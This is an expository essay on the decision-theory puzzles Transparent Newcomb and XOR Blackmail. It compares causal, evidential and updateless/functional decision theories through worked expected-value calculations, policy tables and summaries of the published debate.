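# Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail: choosing when what you see depends on how you would choose

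## The two problems and the theories that answer them

Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of which action an agent should choose given what she wants and believes. In both, a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast. She sees something that depends on the forecast before she chooses. Three theories of rational choice agree about most everyday decisions but give different pairs of answers to these problems, so the problems help show exactly where the theories disagree.

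### The problems

In Transparent Newcomb, an agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor put the million in box B if and only if he expected her to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) stipulates that his forecasts have been correct in 99% of similar cases. He has already made his forecast and left, so nothing she does now can change what is in box B. Suppose she sees that both boxes are full. Should she take both, for $1,001,000, or only box B, for $1,000,000?

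The predictor's rule depends only on what the agent would do if she saw that box B was full. For some agents, he could not follow a looser rule such as "fill box B if she is going to take one box". Suppose an agent would take both boxes if B were full and only B if it were empty. The predictor would then break the looser rule whether or not he filled B.

In XOR Blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter that explained his whole procedure and asked her for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. ("Xor" is short for "exclusive or".) So the letter reaches only owners without termites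 who would pay and owners with termites who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make the predictor infallible to keep the exposition simple. The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

Whether the house has termites is already settled, and paying the $1,000 would not change it. The predictor did not put any termites there and is not offering to remove them. In both problems the agent cares only about money, so dollars can represent everything she values.

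### Newcomb's problem

Transparent Newcomb is a variant of an older puzzle in which the agent cannot see into box B. The physicist William Newcomb devised that puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in an essay of 1969. Since there is nothing for the agent to see, the predictor's rule is simpler: he fills box B if and only if he expects her to take it alone. Nozick made both boxes opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright recall in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), and where later authors give a percentage he wrote only of the agent's "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The payoffs are the same whether or not the agent can see inside:

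| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, and the column is already fixed when the agent chooses. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight. *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026) analyzes how a predictor could become accurate in realistic scenarios and favors taking both boxes in them.

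### Expected utility, by evidence and by causes

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility. She calculates an act's expected utility by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

The difficulty lies in the probabilities, as an example from Schwarz's textbook shows. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing with fun at 5, passing without fun at 1, failing with fun at −2 and failing without fun at −8. Whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the fun than studied, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. If that chance is 90% when she studies and 20% when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 ×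 (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The probability of an outcome therefore has to depend on the act under consideration. In general terms,

EU(*a*) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o*, if *a*) × U(*o*).

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the rival theories as different readings of the "if" in this formula.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each possible outcome of an act by the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. The best act is then the one she would be most pleased to learn she was going to perform. In the original Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, learning that she will take one box makes it 99% likely that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

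Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers what her act would cause and holds everything else fixed. This is commonly written in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation as P(*o* | do(*a*)), the probability of outcome *o* if act *a* were set from outside, changing only the act and its effects. The choice does not affect the contents of box B, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for either act. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes without needing to know *p*.

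The two theories agree about the exam, because there the act causes the outcome. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, which happens easily once somebody is predicting the act. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis attributed the one-boxers' theory to Richard Jeffrey and the two-boxers' theory to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and counted himself among the two-boxers.

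### Updating, and choosing a policy

In Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail, unlike in the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns something between the forecast and the choice, and a theory has to specify what she should do with that information.

The usual answer is that she updates. She replaces her old probabilities by probabilities conditional on the observation, so that her new probability for a hypothesis *H* after observing *x* is

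P(*H* | *x*) = P(*H* and *x*) / P(*x*).

An agent who gave the million even odds before looking into box B gives it a probability of 1 once she has seen it. Standard EDT and standard CDT both build this step in. In the notation of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, slightly simplified, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

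- E[U | *a*, *x*] under EDT,
- E[U | do(*a*), *x*] under CDT,

where E stands for the expected value and *x* for everything she has observed.

There is another way to go about it. Before observing anything, the agent could compare whole policies, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each observation she might make. In Transparent Newcomb she might see a full box or an empty one, and she has two acts available in each case, which makes four policies:

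- take one box whatever she sees,
- take both whatever she sees,
- take one if B is full and both if it is empty,
- take both if B is full and one if it is empty.

In XOR Blackmail, the agent has a decision to make only if it receives the letter, so the only two policies that matter are paying on receipt and refusing on receipt.

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before her observation, then does what that policy prescribes for what she observed. Her act can still depend on what she sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but she does not re-evaluate the policies after looking. Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is closely related. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, and picks the output that would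 have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted, including in the predictor's head. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she also compares policies rather than single acts. Neither a UDT agent nor an FDT agent conditions on her observations when she works out expected utility, a feature that MacDermott and colleagues call "updatelessness". UDT and FDT give the same answers to both problems here.

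### Where the problems come from

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Transparent Newcomb to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006, but a similar problem was in print by 1981. Gibbard and Harper (1976) set out a version of causal decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1978. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a variant of Newcomb's problem from a 1981 reprint of that essay. In this variant, the subject takes the opaque box and learns what is in it before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars from the other box as well. Box B is still opaque, but the agent is in the same position as in Transparent Newcomb because she already knows about the million when she decides about the thousand.

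Transparent Newcomb can also be posed without boxes. Greene adapts a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. In Greene's transparent version, the psychologist tells you before you answer whether he made the deposit.

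The word "transparent" can mislead readers of the older literature. Greene points out that Derek Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent, not that she can see into the boxes.

XOR Blackmail is the newer problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An extended version of that paper, the technical report *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), calls the problem "Evidential Blackmail". In it, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. Rumours are going round about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. A scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is renowned for honesty, and who can predict the agent perfectly because he has its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal.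 If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay, he sends it a message asking for $100 million. The termite letter has the same structure, but it asks the homeowner for $1,000, a thousandth of her threatened loss, while the researcher asks for two thirds of the agent's. By 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares were using the termite version and the name XOR Blackmail.

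Yudkowsky has objected to that name, arguing that the termite letter is not what people normally understand by blackmail. Its sender makes no threat and will not harm the agent whether or not she pays. The letter gives her information about her house, mixed with information about herself. In "Counterfactual Blackmail", a companion problem in the same report, the researcher has released a computer virus that will crash the market unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. That is extortion in the familiar sense, since the payment would prevent the damage.

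### The verdicts

Once the agent in Transparent Newcomb has seen that the box is full and updated on this, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. Under both EDT and CDT, she then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both, and takes both. Under the updateless theories, she compares policies from her position before she saw the box, when its contents still depended on which policy the predictor expected her to follow, and takes one box.

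The letter in XOR Blackmail works differently, because it correlates the agent's act with the state of her house. Given that she has received it, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she has them. Under EDT she pays, because she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. Under CDT she refuses, because paying does not cause the house to be free of termites. Under the updateless theories she also refuses, because her policy affects when she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

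The table adds the original Newcomb's problem for comparison.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb (box B full) | XOR Blackmail (letter received) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | take both boxes | take both boxes | refuse |
| EDT | take one box | take both boxes | pay |
| UDT and FDT | take one box | take one box | refuse |

These answers come from the theories in their standard forms. Some refinements of EDT, such as Jeffrey's later "ratification" procedure, lead to taking both boxes in the original problem too.

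Each problem offers only two acts, so at least two of the three theories must agree on each problem. In Transparent Newcomb, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, and only an updateless agent takes one. In XOR Blackmail, CDT and updateless agents refuse to pay, and only an EDT agent pays. One answer can therefore fit two theories, but an agent's answers to both problems identify which theory it follows.

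The original problem has the same weakness when it stands alone, in practice as well as in theory. Schwarz, in a 2022 post about teaching it to undergraduates, reports that few of the one-boxers in his class were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning would also have them take one box if both boxes were transparent, a case in which EDT recommends taking both. They argued that a commitment to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is there.

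## How a disposition determines what the agent sees

Every agent who meets one of these problems brings a disposition to it: the policy she would in fact follow, whether or not she has ever thought about boxes or letters. The predictor forecasts her act from her disposition and acts on the forecast, and this affects what she sees. In Transparent Newcomb it happens in four steps:

1. The agent has a disposition, for instance to take only box B if she sees that it is full.
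2. The predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box.
3. He fills box B if he expects her to take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty.
4. She looks at the boxes and does what her disposition prescribes for what she sees.

In the original Newcomb's problem, the third step cannot influence the fourth because box B is opaque. MacDermott and colleagues draw the original and transparent versions as graphs in which arrows stand for influence. The transparent version has one more arrow, from the prediction to the decision.

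In XOR Blackmail the predictor also needs to know about the house, because he decides whether to send the letter based on both his forecast and what he has found out about the termites. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares draw the causal graph in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). It has arrows to the predictor from the infestation and from the agent's predisposition, but none from her predisposition to the infestation.

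A stable loop is a disposition, a prediction and an observation that are consistent with one another. For example, an agent who would take only box B, a predictor who expects that, and a full box form a stable loop. If the agent would take both boxes, a full box can be part of a stable loop only if the predictor has made a mistake. A disposition's prior value is the result the agent should expect before she observes anything. We can calculate it from the loops the disposition allows, how likely each is, and how much money she has in each.

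### Four policies in Transparent Newcomb

Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the agents of each disposition. The four possible policies then have these prior values:

| Policy | Chance that B is full | Result if full | Result if empty | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box always | 99% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
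| Both boxes always | 1% | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | 1% | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

The first value, for example, is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000.

The top two policies differ by only $10 because an agent with either of them sees an empty box only when the predictor has misjudged her, which happens one time in a hundred. The forecast concerned only what she would do with a full box, so she is free to take the $1,000 when the box is empty, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out. The bottom two policies differ by $990 because an agent with either of them usually sees an empty box.

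The agent's choice when B is full matters far more than her choice when it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares write *q* for the probability that she takes both boxes when B is empty. Taking one box when B is full is then worth $990,000 + $10*q*, and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990*q* (their text misprints the $10,010). For any *q*, the first sum is at least $990,000 and the second is at most $11,000.

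The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. Let *r* be his accuracy, and compare the best policy that takes one box when B is full with the best policy that takes both. The first has the higher prior value if

*r* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,000 > (1 − *r*) × 1,001,000 + *r* × 1,000.

Collecting the terms gives 1,999,000*r* > 1,000,000, so *r* must be above about 50.03%. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, the first policy is worth $510,490 and the second $491,000.

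The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sum she gives up, so even a slight rise in her chance of getting it is worth more than that sum. Being disposed to leave the $1,000 raises her chance of a full box from 1 − *r* to *r*. In the original Newcomb's problem, the same calculation gives a slightly higher threshold, 50.05%, because a one-boxer there always gives up the $1,000, while in the transparent version she can take it whenever box B is empty.

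These figures depend on the predictor being equally accurate about every disposition, which a good overall record does not guarantee. If 99% of agents would take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts "both boxes" for everyone is right 99% of the time. But he never fills box B, so an agent who would take only box B gains nothing from her disposition.

### Why the rule has to concern a full box

A simpler rule would have the predictor fill box B if and only if the agent will in fact take it alone. MacDermott and colleagues report that some versions of the problem use this rule. For two of the four policies, it fails to determine what box B contains, even if the predictor knows everything about the agent. The table shows which contents of box B complete a stable loop under each rule, assuming the predictor makes no mistakes.

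| Policy | "Fill if she will in fact take one box" | "Fill if she would take one box on seeing it full" |
|---|---|---|
| One box always | full | full |
| Both boxes always | empty | empty |
| One box if full, both if empty | full or empty | full |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | neither | empty |

The agent in the last row takes both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. She makes the predictor break the simpler rule whether or not he fills box B, so she has no stable loop under that rule. Requiring him to be right in only 99% of cases does not help, because he is wrong about this agent every time.

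The agent in the third row has the opposite problem. She takes only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, so the predictor is right whether or not he fills it. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule, one worth $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, and the rule doesn't determine which one occurs. That might depend on which case the predictor imagines first. If he starts by imagining her in front of a full box, he finds that she takes only box B and he fills it, but if he starts with an empty box, he finds that she takes both and he leaves it empty. Her policy, which has the highest prior value under the proper rule, therefore has no definite value under the simpler one.

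MacDermott and colleagues attribute the problem to a circular dependence. Under the simpler rule, the agent's decision depends on what she sees, what she sees depends on the prediction, and the prediction depends on her decision. They remove the circularity by making accurate predictions depend on her policy instead of her act. The policy then determines the prediction, the prediction determines what she sees, and the policy and what she sees together determine the act. A forecast of how she would respond to one particular observation is a special case of a prediction about her policy. The philosopher Christopher Meacham instead stipulated that agents may not have the policies that cause the inconsistency. This also makes the decision problem consistent, but it limits which agents can face it, while the conditional rule works for all four policies.

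The conditional rule makes some of the predictor's forecasts impossible to check. If he predicts that someone would take both boxes on seeing B full, he leaves B empty, so nobody finds out whether he was right. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopedia-style entry, makes this explicit. The predictor's success rate there is based on the people who saw a full box, all of whom took it alone. Some of the people who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they thought they would have taken only B if it had been full. According to the entry, they are probably wrong about themselves, given how well he does in the cases that can be checked.

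The same entry credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a trick that shows how much a transparent box could reveal. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose. She resolves to take only box B if the S&P 500 share index closes higher, and to take both boxes otherwise. The predictor must then forecast the market to forecast her choice. If she sees a full box, she can borrow money, bet on a rise, wait for the close and then do as she resolved. If she sees an empty box, she could also bet on a fall, provided that she would have made the same resolution in front of a full one and that her own trades do not move the market. Whether the box is full gives her information about anything her choice depends on, and that information could easily be worth more than the million.

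### Four worlds in XOR Blackmail

The agent's house either has termites or does not, and she either gets the letter or does not. That makes four possible worlds. With an infallible predictor, each disposition rules out two of them:

| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites** | possible only for a refuser, who loses $1,000,000 | possible only for a payer, who loses $1,000,000 |
| **No termites** | possible only for a payer, who loses $1,000 | possible only for a refuser, who loses nothing |

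A payer is anyone who would pay on receiving the letter, even if it never comes, and a refuser is anyone who would not. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two conditions holds: the agent has termites, or she is a payer. A payer therefore gets the letter only if she has no termites, and a refuser gets it only if she has them.

Each disposition has two stable loops, one for each state of the house. Whether the house has termites determines which loop occurs, whereas no such outside fact selects a loop for the agent with two loops under the simpler filling rule. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, Soares writes that the agent determines which pair of worlds is possible, but since she has no control over whether there are termites, "you're only controlling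 whether you get the letter".

Let *p* be the probability that the house has termites. The expected losses before any letter comes are

- for a payer, 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),
- for a refuser, 1,000,000*p*.

If *p* is 0.1, a payer expects to lose $100,900 and a refuser $100,000. Both expect $100,000 in termite damage. The payer also expects to give the predictor $900, because she has a 90% chance of having no termites and therefore of getting a letter. Refusing has the better prior value for every *p* below 1. At *p* = 1 the two are equal, because a payer is certain to have termites, so she never gets a letter and never pays.

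*XOR Blackmail*, a set of lecture notes by Melas Kyriazi (2023), uses smaller sums. Termites cost 100, the blackmailer asks for 10, and the chance of termites is again 10%. Payers then expect to lose 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and refusers 0.1 × 100 = 10. The gap looks more serious here because the demand is a tenth of the damage instead of a thousandth. It is largest in the stock-market version that Soares and Fallenstein first published. There, the agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, and the researcher demands $100 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million, because the researcher can collect from it 99.6% of the time. An agent that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million.

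Refusers get the letter exactly when they have termites, which is one refuser in ten with *p* at 0.1. The mistaken belief that they never get it probably comes from ordinary blackmail, where it would be correct. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus problem, the researcher strikes only if he is confident that the agent will pay, so a disposition to refuse protects the agent from the demand. In XOR Blackmail, the same disposition saves the agent from paying $1,000 when her house is sound, but it also means that she gets the letter when her house has termites, where a payer would get none.

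A payer gets the letter only if her house has no termites, and a refuser gets it only if her house has them, so an agent who doesn't know her own disposition can't tell from the letter alone whether she has termites. In Melas Kyriazi's notes, the agent is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser. Before any letter arrives, the probability that she is a payer without termites is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that she is a refuser with termites is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She gets a letter only in these two cases. When one arrives, the probability of termites is 0.05 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.1, the same as before, but the probability that she is a payer has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. She can learn from the letter whether she has termites only if she also knows whether she will pay.

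### What the disposition changes

In both problems the agent can give up $1,000 in response to what she sees, and the predictor acts beforehand on a prediction of whether she would. The table compares an agent who would give up the money with one who would keep it. The predictor is 99% accurate in Transparent Newcomb and infallible in XOR Blackmail, where the chance of termites is 10%.

| | Would give up the $1,000 | Would keep the $1,000 |
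|---|---|---|
| Chance that box B holds $1,000,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that the house has termites | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the letter comes | 90% | 10% |

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent's disposition changes how much money there is, because the predictor decides whether to put the million in box B based on what he expects her to do. An agent willing to leave the $1,000 sees a full box 99% of the time, so this willingness costs her $990 on average, but it raises the expected contents of box B from $10,000 to $990,000.

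In XOR Blackmail, the agent's disposition affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes. As Levinstein and Soares put it, termite infestations are equally frequent whether or not people are willing to pay such blackmailers. Being willing to pay costs the agent $900 on average, and in return the letter comes when her house is sound instead of when it has termites. She gains nothing from this, because the letter does not repair anything and nothing in the problem suggests that she could treat the termites more cheaply if she heard about them earlier.

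Both predictors' forecasts affect what the agent sees, but only the forecast in Transparent Newcomb also affects how much money is in the boxes. An agent who compares policies by their prior values will therefore give up $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb and keep it in XOR Blackmail. The theories disagree about what she should do once she has seen the full box or opened the letter.

The contrast holds even if the letter-writer sometimes errs. Suppose he misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of refusers, whatever the state of their houses. A payer then gets a letter if her house is sound and he has judged her correctly, or if it has termites and he has misjudged her. With *p* at 0.1, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so she expects to lose $100,892. A refuser still expects to lose $100,000, because she never pays in response to a letter. But in Transparent Newcomb, if the predictor's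 accuracy is below about 50.03%, the agent who would leave the $1,000 has the lower prior value.

### Observations that cannot occur

If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb never made a mistake, an agent who would take both boxes would never see a full one. Yet the predictor leaves her box empty because of what she *would* do if she saw it full. It is unclear what that means if she could not possibly see it full.

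*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* examines this difficulty in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a close relative of Transparent Newcomb. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. If his predictions are perfect, a traveller who would never pay never gets to town. The statement that she is in town then contradicts the description of the problem, and since anything follows from a contradiction, one can prove from it both that she would pay there and that she would not.

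The essay's solution is to ask about an input instead of a situation. A decision procedure takes in observations and returns an act, so we can take what an agent who pays would observe in town, give those observations to the procedure of an agent who never pays, and see what it returns. The result counts as what the second agent would do in town, and the driver's forecast is correct if it matches. This avoids having to describe a world in which a perfect driver has made a mistake. Similarly, a chess program will return a move for a position that no legal game could reach. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who takes only box B really does see a full box, and the predictor can work out how the two-boxer's procedure would respond to that sight. The essay notes that updateless decision theory already uses something very similar, since its policies include acts for observations that the agent could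 never make.

Soares gives much the same account of XOR Blackmail. To decide whether to write to an owner without termites, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter. If she is a refuser, an infallible predictor will never put her in that position, but he cannot know this until he has worked out what she would do there. Her refusal in the imagined case stops it from becoming real. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this reasoning to backward induction in game theory, which starts from the last move of a game and works back to the first. The players may have to consider what they would do at a point that rational players would never reach.

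Soares's correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors are often inconsistent. Soares agrees that some of their branches are, but says the same is true of every decision problem. If an agent is deterministic, she will do only one of the things she is considering, and a full enough description of her would rule out the others. This is a fair answer to the charge that these problems are unusually defective, but it doesn't help an agent who reasons from conditional probabilities. Suppose she sees a full box and knows that the predictor is infallible. The probability that she sees a full box and takes both boxes is zero, so to calculate the value of taking both, she would have to divide by zero.

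A small error rate removes the difficulty. With a 99% predictor, one in a hundred of the agents who would take both boxes sees a full box, so seeing one is consistent with being such an agent. Arbital stipulates a fallible predictor to avoid the "distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility". An agent who imagines taking both boxes can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, rather than wonder whether her eyes are deceiving her. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if he draws 120, we can easily imagine that he had drawn 1, in which case an agent who never pays would be in town.

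The essay also includes an objection to this fix, which is that an agent might reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards a very slightly imperfect one, so an answer for the imperfect predictor may not hold for the perfect one. This objection has little force against prior values in these two problems. If the predictor's error rate is *e*, taking one box when B is full and both when it is empty is worth $1,000,000 − $999,000*e*, and always taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000*e*. As *e* shrinks to zero, these values move smoothly to $1,000,000 and $1,000, which are the values for a perfect predictor. The objection has more force against calculations that start from the observation, because the value of taking both boxes after seeing B full is then $1,001,000 for any error rate above zero and undefined at zero.

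XOR Blackmail does not need the fix. As long as termites are possible but not certain, both payers and refusers sometimes get the letter, so an agent holding it can consider either act without contradicting anything she has seen. If the predictor is infallible, the letter rules out only two combinations, refusing with a sound house and paying with termites, and she cannot see whether her house has termites. Soares finds the issues easier to think about with a perfect predictor, but he says the problem also works with one who is right 99% of the time. With *p* at 0.1, one in twelve of the letters that reach refusers would then go to a house without termites. Those letters would be false, because neither of the two conditions they describe would hold, even though the predictor sent them honestly.

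## The causal answer: take both boxes and refuse to pay

Gibbard and Harper begin their account of rational choice by noting that a person weighing a major decision can reasonably ask, for each act open to her, what would happen if she performed it. A causal decision theorist asks this in both problems at the moment of choice, after the predictor has acted. By then box B is either full or empty, and the house either has termites or does not.

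There are two ways to suppose that something happened, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates this with Nazi Germany's attempt to develop nuclear weapons. If the attempt had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons, and Germany might have won the war. But if it did succeed in 1944, something must have stopped him from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. In the first kind of supposition, called subjunctive, we keep history as it was up to the relevant time, change just enough to let the event happen, and work out what would have followed. In the second, called indicative, we add the event to our beliefs and adjust the others to fit. A causal agent evaluates her acts by subjunctive supposition, while an evidential agent uses indicative supposition.

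### The calculations

Pearl's *do* operator gives a procedure for subjunctive supposition. The agent draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and takes account of what she has observed. She then sets the act directly and recalculates only the variables downstream of it.

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent's predisposition influences both the forecast and her act. The forecast determines what is in box B, and that determines what she sees. The only arrow out of her act leads to her winnings, so when she imagines taking both boxes instead of one, the contents of box B stay as they are. For an agent who has seen that box B is full, Yudkowsky and Soares give the causal values as

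- E[U | do(take both), full] = $1,001,000,
- E[U | do(take only B), full] = $1,000,000.

The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this calculation. An agent who sees an empty box compares $1,000 with nothing, and also takes both. Causal agents therefore usually find box B empty. One who heard about the problem early enough would bind herself to take one box, but doing so after she sees the million would not help her.

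*Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the same procedure to XOR Blackmail. The infestation influences whether the letter comes, and the letter influences whether the agent pays. Her losses depend on the infestation and the payment. Since the infestation is upstream of the payment, an intervention on the payment does not reach it. The probability of termites is the same whether she imagines paying or refusing, even though the news that she had paid would lower it. If she gives termites a probability of *q* with the letter in her hand, her expected losses are

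- 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 if she pays,
- 1,000,000*q* if she refuses.

Paying costs her $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she doesn't need to work out *q*, which depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. The table is for a case in which she gave termites a 10% chance before the letter came and the predictor is infallible.

| Her earlier probability that she would pay | *q*, after the letter | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
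|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | $917,667 | $916,667 |
| 50% | 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | $2,121 | $1,121 |

An agent who knows that she follows CDT expects to refuse, so she is close to the first row, and the letter means that she has almost certainly lost a million dollars. Paying would add another thousand to the loss.

### Dominance

One act dominates another if it has a better result in every possible state of the world and the choice does not affect which state is actual. The student who decided not to study overlooked the second condition. The original Newcomb's problem meets both conditions, so taking both boxes dominates taking one.

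Schwarz's textbook supports the argument with an imaginary friend, an idea that goes back to Nozick. The friend helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in box B, and will secretly signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" if box B is empty, so that the agent at least gets the thousand, and will also signal "both" if it is full. The agent therefore knows which act is best in light of all the facts, even though she does not know them all. She can follow the friend's advice without looking at the signal, and even if she has no such friend.

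In the original problem, an evidential theorist has an answer to this. The million is much more likely to be there if the agent takes one box than if she takes both, so she should weight the full and empty cases differently for each act instead of comparing the acts case by case. But this answer fails once she can see that box B is full, because only that case is left and its probability is 1 whichever act she considers. She now has the friend's information herself. This makes the dominance argument stronger in Transparent Newcomb than in the original, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. The argument also fits a principle that MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the one that brings the most.

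In XOR Blackmail, refusing dominates paying:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | loses $1,001,000 | loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | loses $1,000,000 | loses nothing |

A friend who had inspected the house would advise the agent to keep her money no matter what the inspection found. But the agent does not know the results, so the argument is only as strong here as in the original Newcomb's problem, and the evidential theorist can give the same answer as before.

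Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument even when the box is open. They point out that whether one act dominates another depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine switching between them. A causal theorist holds the forecast fixed, while a functional theorist holds fixed the match between the forecast and the agent's decision procedure, so that switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They compare the causal theorist to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 as the answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They are right that dominance is no independent argument for CDT, since it presupposes the causal theorist's view of what to hold fixed. But in Transparent Newcomb the causal theorist holds fixed a million dollars that the agent can see, and the agent needs a good reason to treat it as varying with her choice.

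### Choosing in the situation one is in

Schwarz denies that there is such a reason. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His main complaint is that functional decision theorists answer the wrong question. An agent in front of a full box can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and she should take the larger sum. Under FDT, she considers what the box would contain if the theory gave different advice, although she can see what it contains.

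Schwarz supports the point with a case of ordinary blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay wants $1 to keep quiet. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In a later reply to a reader, he adds that how an agent came to face a choice generally has no bearing on what she should do.

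By this standard a causal agent pays the blackmailer $1, because doing so would save her from ruin. She ignores the termite letter because paying the $1,000 would not save her from anything.

Another reader of the post suggested a case that shows how Transparent Newcomb looks without the million, and Schwarz restated it. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She cannot make him return it, but she convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend to him on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. Under FDT Fred should return the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than ending up with $10. Under CDT he should keep all $20, which is already his. The reader suspected that one-boxing appeals to us partly because the original story resembles a moral tale in which greed costs someone a fortune.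 Without the fortune, returning the $9 looks much less attractive. A committed one-boxer can reply that Fred got the extra $10 because he was willing to return $9, so the case tests the strength of the intuition more than the theory behind it.

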